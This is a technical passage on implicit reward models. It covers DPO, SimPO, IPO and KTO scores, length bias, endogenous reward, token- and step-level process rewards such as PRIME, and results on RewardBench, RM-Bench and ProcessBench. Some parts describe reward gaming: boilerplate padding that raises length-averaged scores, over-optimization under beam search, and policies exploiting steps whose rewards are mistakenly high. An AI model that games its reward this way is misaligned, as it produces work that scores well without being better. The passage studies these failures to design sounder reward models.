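The constant $m_0$ is a target margin, which Chen and colleagues describe as a guard against over-optimization. With a beta of 2, the example pair has scores of −2.8 and −3.8, a margin of 1. If the target is also 1, the loss is still 0.69, the same as DPO's at a margin of zero, so training continues to widen the gap. The target is used only in training. Scoring a new response takes one model and a token count.

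Averaging has a weakness too, because predictable text raises the average. Suppose someone appends 20 tokens of boilerplate to the rejected response, each with a log-probability of −0.2. The total falls from −38 to −42, but the average rises from −1.9 to −1.05, and the rejected response now scores higher than the chosen one. Padding can't raise the total log-probability, because each added token lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

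Averaging by length also breaks the link with the RLHF objective, because a policy is exactly optimal for its own scaled log-ratio, as the previous section showed, but not for that log-ratio divided by length. Chen and colleagues add that it is unclear how to sample from length-normalized probabilities, so high accuracy on them may be a poor guide to what the policy will write.

However, the accuracies of 53 and 54% in their table are not a fair test of SimPO, because they come from policies that were trained by adjusting summed probabilities and had their scores averaged only afterwards. SimPO's training at least pushes the averages in the right direction. Similarly, the reference-free results on RewardBench and RM-Bench come from policies that were trained with a reference model and then scored without it, so they don't show how well a policy scores when it is trained without one.

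### Length in a summed log-ratio

Subtracting the reference log-probability removes most of the penalty for length, but length still affects the score. A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so a small, uniform shift per token adds up. If DPO raises the log-probability of a typical token by 0.05, a 400-token response has a log-ratio of 20 and a 100-token response has one of 5, even if labelers would like them equally. At a beta of 0.1, the margin is 1.5, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 82% of labelers would choose the longer response.

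Training can easily produce such a shift. If the chosen responses are longer on average, the policy can reduce its loss by moving a little probability away from the end-of-response marker at every position, which makes any continuation slightly more probable. Moving probability toward the marker makes continuations less probable. The log-ratio is negative on average for text from the reference model, so a policy that has moved far from the reference may give long, ordinary answers very low scores.

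Results on RM-Bench are consistent with biases both for and against elaborate answers. Tülu 2 DPO 13B is right in 86.9% of comparisons where the correct answer has the more elaborate style and in 37.7% where the incorrect answer does. For SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, also tuned with DPO, the figures are 57.5% and 69.4%. Summing over tokens can't explain all of this, because Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an explicit reward model that doesn't use such a sum, has 89.0% and 46.6%. Some of the preference for elaborate answers presumably comes from the training data.

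One correction is to divide the log-ratio by the number of tokens:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Averaging over length removes a uniform shift completely, since the 400-token and 100-token responses both average 0.05 per token before scaling. In the running example, the averages are 0.1 and −0.1, so the chosen response still scores higher. But decisive tokens count for less in long answers. A false statement that lowers the log-ratio by 6 lowers the average by 0.3 in a 20-token answer, but by only 0.015 in a 400-token answer.

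Another correction keeps the sum and subtracts a fixed charge $\lambda$ for each token:

$$s(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \lambda |y|.$$

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that DICE adds a length penalty to the implicit reward and uses continual learning to keep training from depending too heavily on that reward. In the example with the uniform shift, a penalty of 0.005 cancels the bias exactly. Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult because longer answers are sometimes better, and too high a penalty reverses the bias.

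Test sets can also control for length. Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench so that the chosen responses are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. In one subset, the responses of a strong and a weak chat model have the same average length, and more than ten reward models score above 90% on it. This shows that these reward models can tell strong answers from weak ones without relying on length, but not how they behave when the weaker answer is longer.

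### IPO and KTO: different losses, the same log-ratio

Some alternatives to DPO change the loss but keep the reference model. The score is still the log-ratio, but training gives it a different scale than in DPO.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), a method that Azar and colleagues published in 2023, addresses DPO's tendency to push margins toward infinity when each pair has a single label. It replaces the sigmoid with a squared error around a fixed target. Writing $h$ for the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, the loss is

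$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

With a beta of 0.1 the target is 5, which is also the difference in the running example. The IPO loss on this pair is zero, even though the policy still gives the rejected response the higher probability. Chen and colleagues prove an IPO counterpart to their result about the loss needed to reverse a pair. Raw log-probability is therefore no safer as a score with an IPO policy than with a DPO policy.

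The target also changes what a margin means. If 75% of raters prefer the chosen response, the average loss for that pair is lowest at $h = 2.5$ under IPO and at about 11 under DPO. If 99% prefer it, the values are 4.9 and about 46. Both losses put the pair in the right order, but the margin grows in proportion to the majority's lead under IPO and to the log-odds of the preference under DPO, so using an IPO margin in the Bradley-Terry formula would give the wrong probabilities.

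KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, does without pairs. Its data are single responses with a label of desirable or undesirable. Setting aside the weights for the two classes, the loss for a desirable response is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = 1 - \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - z_0\right]\right),$$

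where $z_0$ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. For an undesirable response, the sign inside the sigmoid is reversed. The reference point $z_0$ cancels when an evaluator compares two responses to the same prompt.

A KTO policy may be worse than a DPO policy at scoring responses that start out far on the wrong side of the reference point. DPO's gradient is largest for badly misordered pairs, while KTO's is largest near the reference point and shrinks in both directions. When the expression inside the sigmoid is −5 for a desirable response, the gradient is about 38 times smaller than at zero. This protects the policy from mislabeled data, but training may also leave the scores of difficult examples unchanged.

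### Endogenous reward from an ordinary language model

All these scores rely on some kind of preference training. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim that this training isn't necessary, because any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward model. They call its output the endogenous reward and derive it from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain an expert's behavior.

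The derivation treats writing as a sequence of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total future reward to expect after choosing token $a$ in state $s$, including a bonus for keeping the choice of tokens varied. For a given $Q$, the best policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')}.$$

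A language model computes its token probabilities with the same formula, with its logits (the raw outputs of the final layer) in place of $Q$. Inverse reinforcement learning fits $Q$ to make the expert's text as probable as possible, and next-token training fits the logits to the same objective. *LC-ERD* (2026) makes this argument and concludes that the logits are the $Q$-function.

That conclusion is slightly too strong, because training can't determine the logits completely. For example, adding 10 to every logit at one position changes none of the probabilities. This ambiguity affects scores for single tokens but cancels when comparing whole responses.

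To get from $Q$ back to a reward, the method subtracts the value of the next state, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$r(s_t,a_t) = Q(s_t,a_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1}), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a).$$

Since $Q(s_t,a_t)$ equals $\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + V(s_t)$, the value terms cancel from one token to the next when the rewards are added up. If the value after the last of $n$ tokens is zero, the discounted total is

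$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \gamma^{t-1} r(s_t,a_t) = V(x) + \sum_{t=1}^{n} \gamma^{t-1} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The term $V(x)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, so without discounting ($\gamma = 1$) the endogenous reward ranks whole responses exactly as the raw log-probability does and has the same problems. Chen and colleagues had in effect already tested this ranking when they measured the raw ranking accuracy of reference models, including GPT-2, Pythia, Mistral 7B and other models without preference training. They found low accuracy on all but one of the common preference datasets.

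The survey on reward modeling lists two assumptions behind the proof. The first, that adding a token to the text always leads to the same next state, is true by construction. The second, that the training data are near-optimal expert demonstrations, is doubtful for internet text that repeats common misconceptions. *LC-ERD* describes the recovered reward as capturing the logical consistency of the data. It is more cautious to say that it rewards resemblance to the data, which includes logical consistency only as far as the people who wrote it were consistent.

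Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested a version with a discount factor of 0.93. Li also co-wrote the original proposal. In their benchmark, four responses to the same task differ in style, and each prompt describes a situation that only one of them suits. Every response is right for some prompts and wrong for others, so a constant preference for short responses doesn't raise accuracy. The discounted score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 61.3% pairwise accuracy. Its developers had already tuned this model to follow instructions, so the result doesn't show what next-token training alone can achieve.

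The discount can reverse the order that raw log-probability gives. If all tokens within each response of the running example were equally probable, the chosen response would score −17.7 and the rejected one −20.8. The order changes because later tokens have very little weight. The first ten tokens carry about half of the total weight and the first 30 almost 90%, while responses in the benchmark average between 412 and 1,454 tokens, depending on the category. An opening sentence may be enough to tell a casual answer from a formal one, but an error halfway through a proof would hardly affect this score.

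## Scoring single tokens and reasoning steps

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward also splits into one term per token:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before $y_t$. Summing the terms through a given token gives a score for the unfinished response. The same computation that scores the whole response produces these partial scores, without token or step labels.

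An explicit reward model can also score partial responses, although its standard training doesn't use those scores. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* scores each reasoning step by the change in the reward head's output from one line break to the next.

### Token scores as credit

The split is plain arithmetic and works for any two language models, so it doesn't show that the terms mean anything. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues argue that each term measures the credit or blame due to one token. As in the derivation of the endogenous reward, the state $s_t$ is the text so far and the action $a_t$ is the next token. Let $V^*(s)$ be the reward that the optimal policy can expect from state $s$ onward, minus the KL penalty. The optimal policy then satisfies

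$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t).$$

If only the finished response earns a reward, $r$ is zero before the last token, and the score of every earlier token is the change in expected reward. For example, if a wrong number in a half-written summary lowers the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.1, that number gets a score of −0.4. Later tokens that repeat the mistake get scores near zero, because the expected reward is already low. When the scores are summed over the whole response, the $V^*$ terms cancel except for the one at the start, which equals $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the token-level argument leads to the same DPO loss as before.

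The argument assumes that both responses start from the same prompt, each token leads to exactly one next state, and no reward follows the end of the response. These assumptions are easy to accept for text. It also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model applied to summed token rewards. Even if all of this holds, we can't tell from preferences which token a labeler disliked, because moving reward from one token to another without changing any response's total leaves both the preferences and the optimal policy unchanged.

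The strongest assumption is that the policy is optimal for the labelers' reward. A trained policy is optimal only for its own implicit reward, and the DPO loss constrains only log-ratios summed over whole responses. In the running example, the log-ratios of 3 and −2 could come from the tokens that make one answer better or from tokens unrelated to quality. Enough comparisons would rule out the second possibility, because the irrelevant tokens also appear in other responses, but a finite dataset may not contain enough.

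The direct evidence in *From r to Q* is qualitative. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job interview, then changed the offered salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The token scores of a DPO-trained Pythia 2.8B dropped at both errors and changed little elsewhere. The researchers describe this as an early sign and say larger studies are needed.

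Beam search extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable. In one experiment, using five beams raised the DPO policy's win rate against the preferred summaries by 10 to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which is a sign of over-optimization.

### Training on right and wrong final answers

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the complete solution. Step labels take a lot of work to produce. Math-Shepherd, a widely used method, estimates them by sampling several continuations after each step and checking how many reach the right answer. With ten steps and eight continuations per step, labeling one solution takes 80 further samples.

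Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) propose in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* to skip the step labels. They train an implicit reward model on complete solutions, each with a label $l$ of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One of their losses is the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} = -\,l \log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y)\big) - (1-l) \log\big(1 - \sigma(\hat r(x,y))\big),$$

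which needs no pairs. The score of a partial solution is the scaled log-ratio of its first $t$ tokens:

$$q_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\big[\exp(\hat r(x,y)/\beta)\big].$$

A step's reward is $q$ at the end of the step minus $q$ at the end of the previous one. $q_t$ is an average of the implicit reward over the reference model's possible continuations, with extra weight on the best ones. If half the continuations have a reward of 0.1 and half −0.1, and beta is 0.05, then $q_t$ is 0.066. A larger beta moves $q_t$ toward the plain average of 0, and a smaller one moves it toward the maximum of 0.1.

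Yuan and colleagues argue that this makes $q_t$ more accurate than step labels estimated from sampled continuations. They say that labeling a step good if any continuation succeeds is too generous, and that the share of successful continuations is too low when the sampling model is weak. But the equation holds for any policy, including a badly trained one. It relates partial scores to the model's own scores for complete solutions, which may be wrong.

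The experiments used 33,000 math problems with eight solutions each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model from which the reward models were also trained. Each reward model then picked the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 test problems, judging each solution by its lowest step reward. Three language models of different strength supplied these solutions, and the table gives the mean accuracy over the nine combinations of language model and number of solutions.

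| Scorer | Training labels | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (one sampled solution) | None | 39.1 |
| Implicit, KTO loss | Final answers | 45.7 |
| Explicit, AutoPSV | Estimated steps | 45.7 |
| Log-probability of the untuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None of these | 45.8 |
| Explicit, Math-Shepherd | Estimated steps | 47.8 |
| Implicit, cross-entropy loss | Final answers | 48.4 |
| Explicit, two RLHFlow models | Steps, on other data | 49.1 |
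| Implicit, DPO loss | Final answers | 50.4 |

The implicit model trained with DPO did best, and the cross-entropy version matched Math-Shepherd with about 1/39 of the compute for collecting data and training. The KTO version did no better than the untuned model, although Yuan and colleagues write that all their variants beat the baselines. Math-Shepherd gained only 2 points over the untuned model, so it was a fairly weak baseline. The table also has no explicit outcome model trained on the same solutions, so it doesn't separate the effect of the implicit score from that of using labels that take less compute to collect.

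Leaving out the reference model at scoring time barely reduced accuracy here, which fits the results for RewardBench's reasoning category. Including it increased the compute needed for best-of-N. Best-of-N with an explicit step-level model took 67% as much total compute as with the implicit model when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, and 91% as much when a 70-billion-parameter model did.

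The DPO-trained model was the best scorer but the worst at solving problems. Its accuracy on the test problems fell from 45.2% to 25.8% after training, while the KTO version's rose slightly to 46.6%.

### A solution with a faulty step

Suppose the problem is to find the change from 20 dollars after buying four pens at 3 dollars each. With a beta of 0.05, an implicit model might score a wrong solution as follows:

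| Step | Policy | Reference | Log-ratio | Cumulative | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The pens cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars. | −6.0 | −8.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.100 |
| 2. The change is 20 − 12 = 9 dollars. | −11.0 | −6.0 | −5.0 | −3.0 | −0.250 |
| 3. The answer is 9. | −2.5 | −3.0 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.025 |

The cumulative log-ratio falls at step 2, which contains a subtraction error. The answer in step 3 is wrong but follows from step 2, so step 3's own reward is slightly positive.

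The lowest step reward is −0.25 and the total is −0.125. A correct solution with ten steps of −0.02 each would rank below this one by total reward (−0.20) but well above it by lowest step reward (−0.02).

The cross-entropy loss treats $\sigma(\hat r)$ as the probability that the answer is right, so the cap on implicit rewards also limits this probability. The reference log-probability here is −17, so no policy could raise the reward above 0.85 or the probability above 0.70. Even a perfectly trained model would give short correct solutions a probability well below 1.

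### PRIME: updating the scorer during reinforcement learning

Updating the reward model during reinforcement learning helps to prevent over-optimization, but an ordinary process reward model would need new step labels in every round. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (PRIME), because an implicit model needs only right or wrong outcomes, and the training run collects those anyway. The policy, the implicit reward model and the reference model all start as copies of one fine-tuned model. Each round then goes as follows:

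1. The policy writes four responses to each of 256 prompts.
2. A program checks them. A math answer gets 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 otherwise, and code gets the share of tests it passes.
3. A filter drops prompts that are too easy or too hard for the current policy.
4. The implicit reward model and the reference model compute a log-ratio for every token.
5. The implicit reward model takes a training step on the checked responses, with the cross-entropy loss.
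6. The policy takes a step with PPO's loss, using both the token scores and the outcomes.

For the last step, each token needs an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability. With $K$ responses per prompt, token $t$ of response $i$ gets

$$A_t^i = \sum_{s=t}^{|y^i|} \gamma^{s-t}\Big[ r_\phi(y_s^i) - \tfrac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} \bar r_\phi(y^j) \Big] + r_o(y^i) - \tfrac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_o(y^j).$$

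Here $r_\phi$ is a token's implicit reward, $\bar r_\phi$ its average over a response, $r_o$ the outcome and $\gamma$ a discount factor. If one of four responses is right, the outcome part is 1 for every token in that response and −0.33 for every token in the others. The first part varies from token to token. In the pen example, without discounting and before subtracting the average, it is −0.125 at the start of step 1, −0.225 at the start of step 2 and 0.025 at the start of step 3, so the penalty is largest at the start of step 2, the faulty step.

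Cui and colleagues started from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that averaged 28.8% on seven math and coding benchmarks. After 240 training steps, the model averaged 36.9% with outcome rewards alone and 41.0% with PRIME. PRIME reached 43.9% after 592 steps. The abstract reports this as a gain of 15.1 points over the starting model, but much of that gain would have come from outcome rewards without token scores. PRIME reached the same training reward as outcome rewards alone in 40% as many steps. Each step took about 28% longer, so PRIME was still roughly twice as fast overall.

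Scorers became better at telling right from wrong responses when Cui and colleagues updated them during the run. They also tried EurusPRM, an implicit model they had trained beforehand on about 500,000 additional examples. When they kept it fixed, its accuracy started high and declined. A scorer that started as a plain copy of the policy gave the best results.

Higher benchmark scores don't show that the token scores identify errors, since PRIME could improve results in other ways. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a method called PURE, which is motivated by a related concern. Adding up imperfect step rewards also adds up their errors, and the policy can exploit steps whose rewards are mistakenly high. PURE therefore uses the lowest step reward instead of the sum.

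### Tests of finding the first error

*ProcessBench* (2024) tests error detection directly, with 3,400 solutions to math problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. A scorer must name the first faulty step or declare the whole solution correct. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the scorer's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so a scorer can't do well by always giving the same verdict. *GenPRM* (2025) lists results for EurusPRM and several explicit models of about the same size. The middle columns show results on the OlympiadBench subset.

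| Model | Faulty step found | Correct solution accepted | Mean F1, all four subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM, second version (implicit) | 25.7 | 18.0 | 31.3 |
| Explicit, Math-Shepherd labels | 7.4 | 93.8 | 28.9 |
| Explicit, human labels (PRM800K) | 35.7 | 87.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (explicit) | 55.7 | 85.5 | 73.5 |

EurusPRM and the explicit model with Math-Shepherd labels have similar F1 scores, but EurusPRM wrongly reports an error in 82% of the correct olympiad solutions, while the other model misses nearly all the errors. The explicit model with human labels makes fewer false reports than EurusPRM and also misses fewer errors. More data of the same sort may not bring EurusPRM up to that level. *SCAN* (2025) lists 463,000 training examples for EurusPRM's first version and 693,000 for its second, and their mean F1 scores are 31.2 and 31.3.

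The false alarms may come partly from the normalization constraint. It applies at every token, so an ordinary, correct step tends to score slightly below zero, and a longer step tends to score lower still. This matters more in ProcessBench, where the scorer has to apply one threshold to every problem, than in best-of-N, where all the candidates answer the same problem.

Even in best-of-N, where Yuan and colleagues found it ahead, EurusPRM has since scored below explicit models. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a mean accuracy of 62.0 for EurusPRM, 64.3 for an explicit model trained on Math-Shepherd labels, and 67.6 for the paper's own model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

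On hard problems, a correct final answer is also poor evidence that every step is correct. Among ProcessBench solutions with a correct final answer, a faulty step appears in 3.5% of those in the easiest subset and 51.8% of those in the hardest. An implicit reward model trained on such solutions learns to reward the faulty steps too.

However, an explicit model can do better even without human step labels. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FreePRM*, derive provisional step labels from the final answer and let the model set aside some probability for labels that may be wrong. Their model's mean F1 is 53.0, almost 22 points above EurusPRM's. Allowing for wrong labels is probably essential, because *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low F1 for its own model trained on such provisional labels.

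*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) also uses a language model's probabilities, but it inserts a plus or minus sign after each step and uses the probability of that sign rather than those of the solution's own words. In the results that *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) compiles, a model trained this way averages about 48 on ProcessBench. All these models were trained on different data, so the gaps between their scores are only rough evidence about the scoring method.

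The gap between two models also depends on the benchmark. PRMBench, by Song, Su and colleagues (2025), has 83,456 step labels and covers finer distinctions, such as whether a step is redundant or wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and another explicit model, Skywork-PRM-7B, are 31 points apart on ProcessBench but score 65.5 and 65.1 on PRMBench.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) attributes part of the weakness of implicit step scores to a mismatch between training, where the loss applies to complete solutions, and use, where the model scores partial ones. When the fit is imperfect, errors in individual tokens can cancel in the total score and still distort the step scores. A perfect fit would avoid this problem, because the partial scores would follow from the complete ones. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) similarly describes token-level rewards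 as noisy and prone to generalize poorly.

Larger units may reduce the noise. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) computes one log-ratio for each complete action an agent takes, such as a command, and trains on pairs of trajectories. PRIME can use outcomes between 0 and 1, although the paper states that it works only with binary ones. Its cross-entropy loss accepts any value in that range, and Cui and colleagues use the share of passed tests for code.

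Dividing a solution into steps can change its implicit score. In the experiments in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), the explicit models produce their scores at blank lines inserted between steps. The implicit baseline omits these blank lines because they would change the probabilities of the surrounding tokens. Razin and colleagues attribute much of the implicit models' inaccuracy to this dependence on exact tokens.

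## What public benchmarks report

Most public benchmarks rank explicit reward models above policies tuned with DPO. In the 2024 results for RewardBench, the best explicit model scored 89.0 and the best DPO policy 77.4. On RMGAP, a benchmark from May 2026, an explicit model was 7 points more accurate than an implicit model from the same family. RM-Bench is an exception. When trained on the same preference data, implicit models did better than explicit ones on all four datasets.

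### How RewardBench builds and weights its pairs

RewardBench has four main sections with 2,985 pairs in total. A fifth section collects about 17,200 pairs from older preference datasets.

| Section | Pairs | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a strong model, or highly rated | From a weaker model, or poorly rated |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Follows the instruction | Answers a slightly different prompt, or is a little worse |
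| Safety | 740 | Refuses a harmful request, or answers a harmless one that sounds harmful | Does the opposite |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct program or math solution | Program with a bug, or wrong solution |
| Prior Sets | 17,154 | The one people preferred | The other one |

The easiest chat pairs compare responses from GPT-4 Turbo with responses from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model. Chat Hard draws mostly on LLMBar, a dataset designed to mislead language models used as judges. In many of its pairs, the rejected response is a fluent answer to a similar but different question, so fluency doesn't show which response is labeled as better.

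Lambert and colleagues score DPO policies by their log-ratios, without beta. The overall score is a weighted average of the section accuracies:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{Chat} + \text{Chat Hard} + \text{Safety} + \text{Reasoning} + 0.5 \times \text{Prior Sets}}{4.5}.$$

Prior Sets gets half weight because the older data are noisy and lack clearly defined tasks. Within the first three sections, every pair counts equally. In Reasoning, math and code each make up half of the score. In Prior Sets, the four datasets count equally, so 221 pairs about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness count as much as 9,000 pairs of summaries.

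### The 2024 ranking and the older test sets

Lambert and colleagues evaluated more than 80 models. Nearly all of them are now obsolete, but no later benchmark covers so many DPO policies. These are some of the results:

| Model | Type | Score | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Prior Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Explicit | 89.0 | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
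| Starling-RM-34B | Explicit | 81.4 | 96.9 | 57.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 71.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 79.3 | 96.9 | 58.1 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| StableLM 2 12B Chat | DPO | 77.4 | 96.6 | 55.5 | 82.6 | 89.4 | 48.4 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 70B | DPO | 76.1 | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | DPO | 69.8 | 57.3 | 70.2 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 41.2 |

The last column shows the clearest difference. The leading explicit models score about 71% to 75% on the older test sets, while the DPO policies score close to the 50% expected from random guessing, and sometimes below it.

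Lambert and colleagues conclude that DPO policies fail to generalize to these test sets. They considered whether the explicit models did better only because they were trained on the same datasets. Some were, such as UltraRM-13B, but the Starling models were not. They also say that the limitations of the older datasets need more research, and that the other four sections make DPO policies look better than they are.

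Noisy labels can't fully explain the DPO policies' results, because the explicit models are scored against the same labels. Llama 3 70B Instruct, a chat model the researchers prompted to act as a judge, also reached 70.4 on these sets. The information needed to predict the labels is therefore available to a language model, but the log-ratios of these DPO policies contain little of it.

The Prior Sets section lowers the DPO policies' ranking, but the best explicit models would lead without it. Averaging only the other four sections raises StableLM 2 12B Chat from 77.4 to 81.0 and moves it from eighth to sixth among the open models, ahead of RM-Mistral-7B. ArmoRM also rises, to 90.8, so its lead over Tülu 2 DPO 70B shrinks only from 12.9 points to 11.8.

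The results on Chat Hard are less one-sided. In one LLMBar subset of 134 pairs, where the rejected response answers a similar prompt instead of the one given, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat is right 83.6% of the time, Tülu 2 DPO 13B 71.6%, ArmoRM 67.9% and Starling-RM-34B 31.3%. But in another subset, where GPT-4 wrote the similar prompts, ArmoRM scores 77.2% and Tülu 2 DPO 13B 25.0%. Whether a model's score is implicit or explicit does not predict which of these subsets it will do poorly on.

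Whether a reward model is implicit or explicit also doesn't predict the kind of mistakes it makes on safety. When the request is dangerous, UltraRM-13B, an explicit model, prefers the refusal in only 18% of pairs, and Zephyr 7B Gemma, a DPO policy, does so in 25%. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat makes the opposite mistake, preferring the refusal in 58% of the pairs where the request is harmless.

Training data can matter as much as the scoring formula. The alpha and beta versions of Zephyr 7B are both DPO policies, and they differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data. The filtering for beta removed refusals, and beta scores 61.0 on the safety section, compared with 74.3 for alpha. That difference is larger than the gap between ArmoRM and Tülu 2 DPO 70B on the same section. ArmoRM and Tülu also differ in data, size and Llama generation, so the ranking can't show how much of ArmoRM's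 lead comes from its reward head.

### RM-Bench: the same data, and a lead for implicit models

Many RewardBench pairs combine a strong model's answer with a weak model's, and a scorer can often tell the two apart by style. Liu and colleagues tried to remove this shortcut in RM-Bench by having one model, GPT-4o, write most of the correct and incorrect answers. For chat, they prompted it to insert factual errors into its own correct answers. For math and code, they sampled solutions until one passed an automatic check and another failed. In the safety section, an uncensored version of Llama wrote the harmful answers, and GPT-4o, told to be overcautious, wrote needless refusals.

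One pair consists of two explanations of Schrödinger's cat that differ by one word. The correct one says the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the other says entanglement. URM-LLaMa-3-8B, an explicit reward model, scored the correct explanation 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

DPO policies don't lead the overall ranking here either. The best explicit model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averages 70.1%, while the two DPO policies in the top 20 rank fourteenth and fifteenth, with 64.8% and 63.8%. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, the higher of the two, has the best chat score in the table, 78.6%, but is close to chance on math and code.

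Liu and colleagues got a different result when they compared explicit and implicit reward models trained on the same data. They used models from the public Tülu 2.5 series, which includes both an explicit model and a DPO policy for each of several preference datasets. The implicit scores below use Tülu 2 13B as the reference model.

| Training data | Explicit | Implicit | Implicit lead |
|---|---|---|---|
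| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) | 60.1 | 62.1 | 2.0 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 3.0 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 5.3 |

The smallest of these gaps could be due to chance, because chat makes up a quarter of the average but has only 129 prompts. All four gaps are in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the comparisons use the same test prompts and so aren't independent.

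Liu and colleagues suggest that the implicit models lead because of the reference model, since without it their accuracy drops below that of the explicit models. That inference is weak because DPO trains a log-ratio, and removing half of it would probably make the score less accurate whether or not the implicit model had been better than an explicit one.

The reward models in this comparison are also fairly poor. All eight accuracies are between 52 and 62%, well below the 70% of the best explicit model in the ranking. The result shows that an implicit model is not always worse than an explicit one trained on the same pairs, but not whether the advantage would hold with better data.

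RM-Bench may be more useful than RewardBench for choosing a reward model. Its scores correlated at 0.55 with the performance of policies trained by reinforcement learning, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. However, these correlations come from only four explicit reward models, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level.

### Confidence after typos, synonyms and translation

Accuracy on clean test pairs doesn't show how stable the scores are. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026; first released in December 2025) altered pairs from RM-Bench in ten ways. Five add things like typing errors, extra spaces around punctuation or an irrelevant web link to the prompt. The other five change the responses by lengthening them, adding Markdown formatting, substituting synonyms, translating them into another language, or combining translation with Markdown.

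For each pair, they compute the model's confidence in the chosen response (the Bradley-Terry probability that it is preferred) before and after the change. The effect size is the average drop in confidence divided by the standard deviation of the drops. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. To test whether an average drop could be due to chance, they randomly flip the signs of the individual drops many times and count how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. They also correct for testing many changes at once.

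Two of the 26 models are DPO policies, and 21 are explicit. Neither DPO policy lost a significant amount of confidence on chat pairs when the prompt changed, while 13 of the explicit models did for at least one of the five changes. The effect sizes for changed responses were as follows, with the median calculated from the published results:

| Change to the responses | Tülu 2 DPO 13B | SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (DPO) | Median explicit model |
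|---|---|---|---|
| More length | 0.09 | 0.77 | −0.04 |
| Markdown | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| Synonyms | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Translation | −0.08 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Translation and Markdown | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.17 |

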